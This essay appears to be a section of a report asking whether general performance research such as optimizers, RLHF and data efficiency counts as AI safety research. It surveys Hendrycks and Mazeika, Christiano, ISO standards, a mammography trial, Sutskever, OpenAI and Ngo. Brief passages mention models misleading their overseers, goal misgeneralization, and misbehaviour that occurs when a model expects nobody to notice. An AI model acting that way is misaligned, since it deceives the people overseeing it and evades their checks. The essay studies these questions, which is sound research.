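where r₁ and r₂ are how good the outputs really are by that person's standards, and β is how reliably the person judges them. If output 1 is better by one unit, someone with a β of 3 picks it about 95% of the time and someone with a β of 1 about 73% of the time. With a β of zero, the choice is a coin toss.

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) studies what happens when β varies between teachers and between questions. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers with different areas of expertise. In one task, training a simulated figure to walk, the average reward rose from 259 to 890 when they sent each comparison to the most expert teacher instead of a random one, though real developers wouldn't know which teacher that was. This is a large improvement in learning from feedback, but whether it improves safety depends on one's view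 of RLHF.

In their answers to the questionnaire, they said they hoped better feedback would help models with tasks where success is hard to measure, such as alignment research. Performance on these tasks would then not fall too far behind that on tasks with an easily measured target, such as maximising profits. But they accepted that RLHF had already produced significant capability gains in language models and that further improvements might hasten dangerous AI. They expected the net effect on existential risk to be positive but said they were uncertain, and they referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing argument.

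That argument is that users prefer smarter models. A model trained on people's ratings of summaries, answers and code will learn to produce better ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather researchers model more enduring human values, such as friendship and knowledge, than people's preferences about how well a model does its tasks.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post published soon after the release of ChatGPT. Christiano thinks researchers will struggle to make progress on the more difficult alignment problems without implementing a basic solution first. Several more ambitious proposals also need a way to learn from expensive human judgements, and RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models that mislead the people overseeing them. But Christiano doesn't think improving RLHF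 automatically counts as alignment research. Researchers still need an argument that their work addresses an important failure.

Much of the dispute in the comments was about how far RLHF had sped up AI development. Christiano had written that RLHF wasn't very important commercially, because training models to imitate good examples works nearly as well. One critic found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic attributed that success mostly to RLHF and thought the success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano attributed it more to the chat format, easy public access, and people not having noticed how good language models had become.

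The evidence was inconclusive. Commenters compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained on outputs that people had rated highly, with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. But OpenAI might have changed other things between the two, including the pre-training data. The critic also cited Microsoft's chatbot Sydney as a product that was not "economically viable" without RLHF, but this relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

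The two sides were closer on the numbers than they had seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion would speed up progress perhaps three to five times as much as typical AI investment, because more of it would go directly toward general AI. These are all rough guesses, but they narrow the disagreement to the size of a downside that both sides acknowledge.

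The differential test, as Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it, could also easily miss this downside. RLHF might hardly change a model's score on a reasoning test and still attract billions of dollars by making the model pleasant to talk to. Counting as a capability anything that makes AI more valuable would catch such cases, but most successful safety research would then have a capabilities externality, because customers also pay for systems that don't lie to them or break down in unusual conditions.

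### Whether capabilities have to come first

Christiano's defence resembles an objection Hendrycks and Mazeika had already considered, that researchers need to advance capabilities to study some long-term safety problems. They reply that researchers can study plenty of important and neglected problems with existing models. For the rest, they say, safety researchers can wait until others have built more capable models and use those.

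Some research teams make the bolder argument that they should build powerful AI before less well-intentioned competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone could reliably maintain a large lead over the whole field. They think that even if a team could, spending more on safety research might reduce the risks further.

This is a good reply to someone who counts optimizer research as safety research because safety researchers will need better models. It is less convincing as a reason to exclude RLHF, because the early RLHF researchers wanted to find out how the method would fail, and they couldn't do that without making it work.

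One commenter argued to Christiano that the early alignment work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, but if safety researchers benefited from having RLHF early, any harm from companies having it early counts too.

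Hendrycks and Mazeika's most cautious advice is to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. Christiano thinks this gives up too much, and would rather have ten units of safety progress and one unit of capability progress than one unit of safety progress and no capability progress. He would instead judge work by its safety progress minus X times how much it accelerates AI, where X is how bad the acceleration is.

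If capability points stand in for acceleration, Christiano's formula gives the optimizer in the invented example a score of 5 − 10X, the detector 8 and the new recipe 10 − 10X. When X is 0.5, the scores are 0, 8 and 5, exactly the gains over the trend. So the differential test gives the same answers as the formula when X equals the slope of the trend, but there is no particular reason why it should. The slope is how much safer models usually get with each extra capability point, while X is how much harm that point does in ways the safety score leaves out.

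Someone who thought the harm was small and set X at 0.1 would rank the recipe above the detector, 9 to 8, and give the optimizer a 4. But Christiano wouldn't use this to defend general performance research. Christiano thinks the most important thing is how safe AI systems are by the time they reach a dangerous level of capability, and that getting them there sooner doesn't help.

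## The case for counting performance as safety

The directness test and the differential test both separate better performance from safety, even when better performance has good effects. Engineers who work on cars or medical devices have less reason to separate the two. If a wrong output can injure someone, reducing the error rate is part of their job, and a training method that lowers it looks like a contribution to their field. Some AI researchers go further and suggest that unreliable learning is what makes AI hard to align, or that safety and capabilities advance together so closely that discussing them separately is a mistake. If any of this is right, ETO may be wrong to exclude better optimizers and architectures that need less data.

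### Performance limits as a source of hazard

The car industry's standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. But a driver-assistance system can be dangerous without malfunctioning, because its camera and software may work as designed and still misread the road. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers these cases.

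Some of the hazards come from gaps in the specification, for example if it leaves out an uncommon road sign. Others come from what ISO calls a performance insufficiency, meaning a limit on technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when something in the scene triggers it. In ISO's example, a car on a highway brakes because its automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The trigger is whatever caused the mistake, and the insufficiency could be "low accuracy of perception". ISO notes that such problems are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

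The braking example strongly supports counting accuracy as part of safety. The system wasn't accurate enough, and the engineers responsible for safety have to deal with that even though nobody attacked the system or gave it a bad goal (ISO covers cyberattacks in a separate standard).

However, a limit on performance only counts as an insufficiency in ISO's sense if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. Until engineers have established that, ISO calls it a *potential* insufficiency. Some limits are dangerous only in combination. ISO describes a highway assistant that may steer wrongly in some conditions, with a camera meant to detect when the driver isn't paying attention. An accident requires a steering error, an inattentive driver and a camera that fails to detect the inattention, so a better camera could prevent it even if the steering got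 no more accurate. Engineers can also restrict where the system operates or have it hand control back to the driver.

### Accuracy in European law and NIST's framework

Accuracy will also become a legal requirement in the European Union. The EU AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and by what measure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

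Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, trace these requirements to product safety and the protection of health and fundamental rights. They also ask why a law is needed, since companies already want accurate products. In its impact assessment, the Commission concedes that a company "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works", but argues that a legal requirement will make substandard companies improve. So the law is meant to bring the worst products up to an acceptable level, which is different from encouraging researchers to make AI more accurate in general.

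The legislators also listed robustness and cybersecurity separately from accuracy, which suggests they didn't expect accuracy to ensure the other two. Nolte and colleagues complain that Article 15 doesn't make clear what role accuracy should have in measuring robustness and cybersecurity.

The US standards agency NIST gives performance a more basic role. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework treats "valid and reliable" as the base for all the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe". The idea is that a system can't be trustworthy in other ways if it doesn't do its job correctly under the conditions in which people use it. But NIST still lists "safe" separately, which implies that a system could be valid and reliable without being safe. It also warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension.

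### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening offers some of the best evidence that accurate AI can protect people. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. In one group, an AI system sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas, and radiologists used this to decide how to read them. In the other, two radiologists read each scan without AI. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms.

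This seems relevant to safety because a missed cancer is a wrong output that can also seriously harm a patient, and the trial compared the new system with what hospitals were already doing.

The detection rate doesn't show how much harm the AI prevented, though. The harm that screening is supposed to prevent includes interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppose the groups were the same size and the group without AI had 100 interval cancers. Its detection rate of 73.8% would mean that screening found about 282 cancers. The AI group would have 88 interval cancers, and its detection rate of 80.5% would mean that screening found about 363. Screening with AI would therefore have found about 81 more cancers, with 12 fewer interval cancers.

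| Group | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Share found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 282 | 100 | 73.8% |
| With AI | 363 | 88 | 80.5% |

The radiologists with AI found about 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer cancers came to light between that screening and the next. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have come to light later, and some might never have made the woman ill. Finding a cancer early can still save her life, but even in this very favourable case, researchers have to measure the harm prevented separately from accuracy.

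The trial has a good claim to be safety research under ETO's definition, since ETO's list of topics includes testing systems where people will use them. The AI's training method has a weaker claim. The developers may have used an optimizer that also trains chatbots and advertising systems, and they couldn't learn from the Swedish results whether that optimizer makes those systems less harmful.

### Average errors and dangerous errors

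The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a committee of US engineers and computer scientists, defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. This definition seems at first to favour counting performance as safety, because fewer errors should mean less frequent harm and therefore less risk.

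But the committee doesn't expect better training to be enough. An error rate of 5% on ImageNet counts as excellent, while safety standards require critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion. The committee considers this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". If each new generation of models halved the error rate, it would take about 26 generations to get from 5% to one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because ImageNet errors are per image and safety engineers often count failures per hour of operation, but using the same units wouldn't close a gap that large.

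The errors that matter for safety may also differ from those that most affect average accuracy. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, explains that machine learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, particularly where a mistake could mean hitting a pedestrian or a factory worker.

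Suppose a system makes a million decisions with an error rate of 5%, and one error in a thousand is dangerous. Better training lowers the error rate to 4%. This may remove dangerous and harmless errors in equal proportion, or only harmless ones, which are far more common in the training data. Separately, engineers can add a guardrail that stops 90% of the dangerous errors before they cause an accident.

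| System | Error rate | Errors | Dangerous errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 50,000 | 50 |
| Better training, only harmless errors removed | 4% | 40,000 | 50 |
| Better training, all kinds of error reduced equally | 4% | 40,000 | 40 |
| Original with guardrail | 5% | 50,000 | 5 |
| Equal reduction plus guardrail | 4% | 40,000 | 4 |

A paper on the new training method would normally report only the error rate, which is the same whether the method prevents ten dangerous errors or none. The guardrail prevents 45 dangerous errors without changing the model's error rate.

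Someone who takes the performance view could reply that guardrails need good performance too. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if both of its detectors miss that person. If each detector misses one pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss one in 10,000. If better training cuts each detector's miss rate to one in 1,000, both miss one in a million, so a tenfold improvement in each detector reduces joint misses a hundredfold.

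This may be the best argument for expecting large safety benefits from general improvements, but it depends heavily on the detectors' errors being independent. Two detectors trained on similar data will tend to miss the same unusual things, such as a person carrying a large mirror, and then the second detector adds much less. Engineers would have to test the combined system to find out how much it adds.

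That sort of testing is a large part of what the committee wants researchers to do. According to Frueh, Dietterich wants developers to collect data that covers the actual environment, including its variations in weather and lighting, and to build systems that can detect when they have met something new. A car that is uncertain about what it sees should slow down and take more pictures. Some of this work will raise accuracy, but it should still count as safety research. An engineer who adds pictures of road signs to the training data because the car keeps braking for them is doing safety-targeted research, even if the main result is a higher score. The argument from engineering therefore succeeds for accuracy on a known hazard in a particular application, but not for average accuracy on a general benchmark, where nobody has checked which errors went away.

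### Poor learning as a cause of accidents

The performance view also has some support in the alignment literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of AI systems. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective, or chosen the right one but been unable to check often enough whether the system is meeting it. In other accidents, the objective is right and the system would behave well if it understood its situation, but it has learned from too little or badly chosen data, or the model isn't expressive enough.

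General performance research deals with several of these causes. A data-efficient architecture helps when there is too little data, and a stronger model helps when the old one wasn't expressive enough. If an accident caused by a weak model is a safety problem, then building a stronger model seems to be a way to solve it.

But Amodei and colleagues proposed different research for this class of accidents. One problem was safe exploration, or how a system can try things out without doing serious damage. For example, a cleaning robot might experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The other was distribution shift, as when a robot learns to clean offices and then uses the same methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Both problems are about how a system should behave while its knowledge is inadequate. A robot that learns from fewer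 examples would make fewer mistakes along the way, but putting the mop in the outlet even once could do serious damage.

### Sutskever's suggestion about generalization

In November 2025, Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). Sutskever said that AI models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thought models are like the first student, only more so.

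Sutskever then applied this to alignment. He said that a system's ability to learn human values is fragile, as is its ability to pursue them once learned, and asked, "Are these not all instances of unreliable generalization?"

The argument could be spelled out like this:

1. Developers can't give a system an example of every situation in which human values matter.
2. So the system has to extend those values from the examples it has seen to situations it hasn't.
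3. Current systems are unreliable at extending what they have learned, whether it is a programming skill or a value.
4. A way of learning that fixed this in general would fix it for values too.

If this is right, research on learning reliably from little data is alignment research, and arguably more important than much current alignment work. ETO's example of an architecture that needs less training data would be close to the centre of the field. The argument is also stronger than the usual one, that more accurate systems are more robust, because it applies to a system's aims as well as its mistakes.

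Sutskever didn't claim to have shown any of this. He asked what would happen if generalization were much better, and said that such questions were "still unanswerable".

Even if Sutskever is right, most existing work on data efficiency might not count as alignment research. Patel distinguished between how much data a model needs and how hard it is to teach a model what people want, and suggested only that the two might be related. Kim and colleagues trained better models on a fixed amount of text, but they measured the improvement mainly by the loss on more text of the same kind. A model could achieve a very low loss and still extend its values badly to a situation unlike anything in its training. To count on Sutskever's grounds, a paper would have to show some improvement in unfamiliar situations.

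### Goal misgeneralization

A more fundamental problem with the fourth step is that a system's skills can carry over to a new situation when the goal its designers intended does not. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

The standard example is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to play a video game in which it runs through a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers later moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and monsters skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

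During training, an agent whose goal was to get the coin and an agent whose goal was to reach the far right would have earned the same reward. No optimizer, however fast, could have used that reward to tell the two goals apart. A more data-efficient method would have needed fewer levels to produce a skilled agent, but those levels would have contained no more evidence about which goal the designers intended. When the researchers changed a small share of the levels by putting the coin in a random place, the agent missed it much less often.

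An ordinary robustness failure would have made the agent incompetent, for example by making it fall into a pit. Here the agent failed while remaining competent. NSF was worried about this kind of failure, which greater capability could make worse.

Sutskever could answer that ignoring the coin is itself bad generalization. A person who had played a few games would probably guess that coins are worth collecting. A model with broad knowledge of people might make the same guess, in which case better learning would have fixed the goal as well as the skills. This answer is reasonable, and the coin experiment doesn't refute it, because the agent knew nothing about the world outside the game. The disagreement depends on whether a single ability produces both reliable skills and reliable values, or whether developers have to get the values right separately.

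Some of what Sutskever told Patel points toward the second possibility. Sutskever described a man who had no emotions after suffering brain damage. The man was still articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever compares emotions to a value function, the part of a learning system that estimates how well things are going, and thinks evolution may have hard-coded some of it. He also thinks evolution built in people's desire for good standing in society, though he finds it mysterious how. If people have reliable values partly because evolution gave them the right desires to start with, then a machine that merely learned as efficiently as a person might not acquire those values. Experiments on how far alignment training carries over to new situations can provide better evidence than analogies with people, which can't settle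 the question.

The same research would also greatly affect capabilities. Sutskever said that nobody yet knows how to build a system that would become superintelligent, and that a lot depends on understanding reliable generalization. He also worried that people might not like the results if an extremely powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal, and thought it would help to cap the power of the most powerful systems. On this view, work on generalization could be alignment research and still fail the differential test, because it might increase a system's capabilities more than it improves the system's goals.

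### OpenAI on joint progress

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI also argued against separating safety from capabilities. It called discussing them separately "a false dichotomy" and said that researchers often have to advance both at once. Its reasons were that the two are correlated in many ways and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

Two sentences later, however, OpenAI added that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress" should increase. Increasing that ratio requires distinguishing the two kinds of progress, so the claim is much weaker than the phrase about a false dichotomy suggests.

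The added sentence is also close to the differential test. In the invented example from the previous section, the new optimizer added half a point of safety per point of capability, the same as the trend, and the new training recipe added a full point. To increase the ratio, OpenAI would need more work like the recipe or the anomaly detector, rather than more optimizers that only match the trend.

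*Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* sets two versions of the text side by side, showing that the sentence about the ratio wasn't in an earlier draft. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had commented on that draft for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Soares agreed that everything is "intertwined to some degree", but argued that researchers can still avoid pushing the capabilities frontier and concentrate on alignment. He thought that if progress on capabilities stopped, there would be many years' worth of alignment work to catch up on, such as understanding how models work internally.

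Soares's reply seems right about correlation. Height and weight are correlated too, and doctors still measure them separately. But OpenAI has a better argument, which is that some safety methods work only because the models are capable. OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, gives several examples. AI-written critiques have helped people notice flaws in a model's output, and OpenAI used the reasoning ability of its model o1 to improve that model's own alignment. The company hopes that future AI will make it practical to prove mathematically that software is safe, which has so far taken people too much work to do on a large scale.

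These are real benefits of capability, but in each case someone also had to do the safety work. A model that reasons well can work out whether a request breaks a rule, but it won't necessarily refuse unless its developers train it to. OpenAI wrote in that statement that "intelligence alone is not a guarantee" of good results. It no longer treated the relationship between the two as obvious, and said it had yet to fully understand or measure it. One difficulty it mentioned is that safety is harder to optimize than, say, skill at mathematics, because it depends more on context and is harder to measure.

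In the same statement, OpenAI said it wanted to learn how to optimize safety and capability "under a unified objective". If it succeeded, a better optimizer would improve both at once, and the case for counting optimizer research as safety research would be considerably stronger. But it would be stronger only because other researchers had found a way to put safety into the objective. Until they do, a faster optimizer will mostly speed up progress on whatever is easiest to measure.

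In 2026, OpenAI acted as if there were a fairly clear difference between safety work and capabilities work. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face, along with early evidence that an upcoming model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. It described plans to secure OpenAI's research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and advance alignment research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources toward safety, which it could hardly have done without some way to tell the two kinds of work apart.

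On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still think building smarter AI is imperative, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each step up in capability. In its policy plans, OpenAI also supports international standards for deciding when companies should slow or halt their work, even if capabilities then advance more slowly.

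This is consistent with what OpenAI wrote about correlation in 2023. Better models may well be safer in many ordinary uses and teach safety researchers more. But OpenAI now expects that at some point a further gain in capability could make people less safe unless the safeguards are ready first, so it can't also treat every gain in capability as a gain in safety.

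## Sorting by the researcher's aim, or dropping the two-way split

Whether a paper is safety research depends on its subject under the directness test and on its effects under the differential test. It could instead depend on the researcher's aim. Developing a faster optimizer would then be safety research if the aim was to make AI less dangerous, but not if it was to save money.

### The Safety Conception

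The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend a rule of this kind, which they call the Safety Conception, in *What Is AI Safety?*. They hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They don't claim that the Safety Conception describes how people already use the term. Many safety researchers would probably accept it if someone proposed it, but in practice they often treat work on biased algorithms, misinformation or privacy as marginal, although all of these involve harm.

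They judge which concept is best by how well it serves two purposes. The concept should explain what unites the field's typical research programmes, which range from anomaly detection to philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power. It should also help reduce the harm AI causes, if only indirectly, by influencing research priorities and policy.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that narrower definitions serve both purposes worse. If AI safety covered only catastrophic risks from future systems, it would arbitrarily exclude a lot of work on robustness and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), because researchers mostly do that work on present models. If it were defined as a branch of safety engineering, it would exclude the arguments about power-seeking, which don't use engineering methods. A wider definition would also do worse, because it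 would let in projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and it is hard to see what would unite them all.

The argument against a wider definition is the one that matters for optimizers, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't discuss them. Researchers usually develop optimizers to make training faster, so the Safety Conception excludes most optimizer papers. It includes new architectures designed to have a safety-relevant property, such as transparency. It excludes some work with an ethical purpose, such as research on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or on how technology could enable new forms of political representation.

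### One optimizer paper with two aims

Suppose two teams independently invent the same optimizer, run the same experiments and find that it needs a third fewer tokens to reach a given loss. One team wants to cut its employer's computing bill. The other wants to make retraining cheaper because university safety groups can't afford to retrain models to check whether their fixes work. On a straightforward reading of the Safety Conception, only the second team is doing safety research. The directness test excludes both papers, and the differential test must give both the same result, because the optimizer has the same effects whoever invented it.

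People do have motives like the second team's. In a comment on the online post *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned*, one reader used data efficiency to argue that the line between safety and capabilities is less clear than it looks. Data efficiency is an established area of mainstream machine learning, and the commenter didn't think it appeared on any safety agenda. But a system that learns human values from examples may need to be much more data-efficient than current ones. Otherwise, collecting the examples will take a long time, and developers in a race may be tempted to cut corners. The commenter wasn't sure whether safety researchers should therefore work on data efficiency, but someone persuaded by the argument could sincerely develop ETO's more data-efficient architecture to reduce harm.

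One of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objections to a rival definition of AI safety also counts against their own. If AI safety meant work on catastrophic risks from future systems, they argue, two papers could report similar experiments and only one might qualify, because only one set of researchers had described the work as relevant to the future. They call this gatekeeping. On the straightforward reading, their Safety Conception separates the two optimizer papers in much the same way.

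They could reply that a project's aim is different from a researcher's reasons for taking it on. A surgeon may operate mainly to pay off a mortgage, but the aim of the operation is still to make the patient better. The aim of both optimizer projects is likewise faster training, whatever the second team hopes will result from it. This reading seems more sensible to me, but it makes the Safety Conception similar to the directness test, because a project's aim in this sense is more or less its subject.

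The distinction matters less to a funder than to someone who counts papers. In the research community that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, people would prioritise projects by how much they expect each one to reduce harm. An optimizer paper meant to reduce harm could then belong to the field and still rank near the bottom. But ETO's statistics only count papers, so each one is either included or left out.

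Someone who read only the abstracts would struggle to sort papers by aim. They would exclude the second team's paper if its abstract didn't mention the team's motive, and they might count the first team's paper as safety research if the team added a sentence about helping safety researchers.

### The exchange between Ngo and a commenter

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, had a similar argument with a reader of *Defining alignment research* (2024). The post is about alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with what AI systems try to do. The reader proposed defining alignment research as research aimed primarily at making AIs aligned, and capabilities research as research aimed primarily at making them more capable.

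Ngo answered with two awkward cases. In the first, many interpretability researchers just want to know how neural networks work, so by this definition they aren't doing alignment research, even if their results prove very useful for it. In the second, someone might design a training run for a frontier model so that alignment researchers can study the result. Ngo was willing to bet that part of the AI company Anthropic's scaling team, which trains ever larger models, has this aim. The definition would count their work as alignment research, and presumably also the work of anyone who built them a better optimizer.

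The commenter accepted the first case and called such work basic science rather than alignment or capabilities research. The commenter also thought motives were easier to judge than Ngo supposed, because people usually state them and because researchers know their own motives better than they can predict the long-term effects of their work.

Ngo replied that someone could read all of Chris Olah's interpretability papers and still not know whether Olah counted as an alignment researcher under the commenter's definition. Olah is a prominent interpretability researcher, and Ngo thinks few people have done more for alignment. Even Ngo, who knows Olah, couldn't say how much of Olah's motivation was concern about alignment and how much was curiosity. Ngo also feared that grants would go to people who "express the right shibboleths", and that communities that select for belief become factional.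 In Ngo's reading of history, curiosity about a subject is one of the best predictors of important breakthroughs.

Ngo and the commenter disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter wanted to persuade researchers to change the question they ask themselves every morning, but agreed that grantmakers should judge a proposal by how useful it looks for alignment, not by the applicant's intentions. A definition based on goals may be fine as advice to oneself, but Ngo has the better case when it comes to classifying other people's papers.

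People who judge research by its content also disagree. Another commenter thought Olah's work was interesting but nearly irrelevant to alignment, about as relevant as the work of top capabilities researchers.

### Ngo's criteria

Ngo thinks the words "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful mainly for describing AI systems, and cause trouble when people use them to describe research. Even for systems, the definitions need care. The person who opened the online discussion *Alignment and capabilities* pointed out that if alignment means doing what the programmer intends, a chess program becomes more aligned whenever it wins more games. Someone replied that alignment could be defined by what the AI is *trying* to do. The chess program was always trying to win, so playing better doesn't make it more aligned. The same person listed the optimizer Adam, from which AdamW derives, among the advances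 in capabilities but not alignment.

When people try to sort research by whether it makes systems more aligned or more capable, Ngo sees three problems:

- The effects of research are hard to predict. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws for objects on Earth. Methods for catching an AI's mistakes may also produce better training data, and interpretability may help developers get more capable behaviour out of a model.
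- Researchers disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is very difficult tend to regard most existing work as useless or harmful.
- Most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research from the point of view of someone worried about human-level AI. It improves performance in a fairly narrow domain and is unlikely to generalize far. Ngo calls it *applications research*.

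The first two are also problems for the differential test, which depends on the effects of research. The third shows that research that isn't safety research isn't necessarily capabilities research. A paper on a better tumour detector, for example, would usually be applications research. Muon is different, because developers can use it to train almost any large model.

Ngo doesn't think people can reliably sort individual projects by their impact, and recommends looking for two features instead. One is a focus on the worst case. Like Dietterich, Ngo contrasts this with the usual focus on average performance, but Ngo's worst case is misbehaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mostly when a model expects nobody to notice. Ngo compares this to computer security, which would ideally be part of ordinary software engineering but in practice takes different skills and usually a team whose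 main priority is security. Ngo accepts that highly principled capabilities research could in theory help with alignment, but expects the pressure to improve average performance to get in the way.

The other feature is a scientific approach, which tries to understand how models work and not only to make them work. But Ngo expects most scientific work on optimizers to be useful mainly for designing better optimizers, "rather than understanding the models that result". So the research should examine the model's cognition, meaning what goes on inside it, and not only its behaviour. In the coin experiment, for example, the agent's behaviour during training didn't reveal its goal.

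Ngo combines the two features in a grid, with a typical example in each cell:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimization science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. AI control means limiting the damage a model could do even if it tried to cause harm. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of agents with goals. Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the top left corner and alignment research as work near the bottom right, with a spectrum in between.

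A paper that introduces a faster optimizer belongs in the top left, with scaling. A paper that explains why some optimizers are faster belongs one cell down. If every step right or down counts equally, which Ngo doesn't say, the second paper is as far along the spectrum as RLHF. Adversarial robustness is two steps from the top left and two from the bottom right, so a paper on an optimizer that made models much harder to attack might count as halfway to alignment research at most.

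Ngo admits that the placements are subjective. Adversarial robustness is in the engineering row because the best defences still seem unprincipled, even though researchers have studied attacks rigorously. After the exchange about goals, Ngo also agreed that the grid should account for how feasible a line of research is, since otherwise it would seem to imply that everyone should move to agent foundations.

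An outside reader could apply the grid to an abstract more easily than a rule about motives, since it's usually clear from an abstract whether the researchers built or explained something, and what they measured. But looking only for the words "worst case" could lead a reader to put a proof in the wrong column. Theorists often prove worst-case guarantees for optimizers, and these are about how many steps training could take on an unfavourable problem, not how badly the trained model could behave.

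A long comment on *Defining alignment research* suggests changes that would help with this. The commenter would replace the split between cognition and behaviour with one between research that explains a mechanism and research that only records a pattern. A study of a model's internals can still be superficial if it finds only that changing some setting improves performance, as many optimizer papers do. The commenter would also replace the split between average and worst cases with one between methods that are good enough only if developers can tolerate failures and fix them afterwards, and methods that work when even one failure is too many. The commenter also recommends precision, and research that covers people as well as machines, because people are often confused about what they want. Most optimizer papers would do well only on precision. Someone outside the field could usually recognise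 precision from an abstract, but would need to know the field to tell a real explanation from a superficial one.

### Scoring each risk separately

Some people would rather stop sorting research into safety and capabilities. *Deconfusing capabilities vs alignment* objects that much of the debate reduces a lot of complexity to single quantities to maximise. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* goes further and calls the division a myth, partly because advances in safety almost always bring powerful AI closer. For example, a person could ask a truthful AI for help building an unsafe one.

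One proposal from an online discussion is to assess research by its effect on each of many risks and benefits. For example, better methods of supervising AI make a system less likely to learn the wrong objective from inaccurate feedback, but they also make AI more profitable, which may hasten misuse or an arms race. Calling the work "safety" or "capabilities" hides one of these effects. Under this proposal, a line of research that still looks better for humanity than most others perhaps deserves to be called safety research.

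An assessor of a new optimizer would have to estimate how it affects accidents caused by ordinary mistakes, the chance that a system pursues the wrong goal, and the number of people who can afford to train a dangerous model. Some of these effects might be good and others bad, so the assessor would also have to weigh them against each other. This may be worth the effort for a funder choosing between ten large grants. Someone who has read only the abstract of an optimizer paper couldn't do it, because the abstract contains almost none of the necessary information.

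The commenter who raised data efficiency suggested something similar for whole approaches to machine learning. Researchers would make a table comparing approaches that might replace deep learning on desirable properties, such as interpretability and resistance to attack, and then promote whichever approach did best. The commenter compared this to promoting an alternative to the programming language C in the 1980s, because the way C stores text has caused many security problems. Someone replied that most cells would just contain "no" or "maybe if we did more research".

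TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that people in this argument may often want to know whether someone is "a good person for doing this research" or just an employee of an AI company. That would help explain why the label "safety research" matters so much to researchers whose work would be the same without it.

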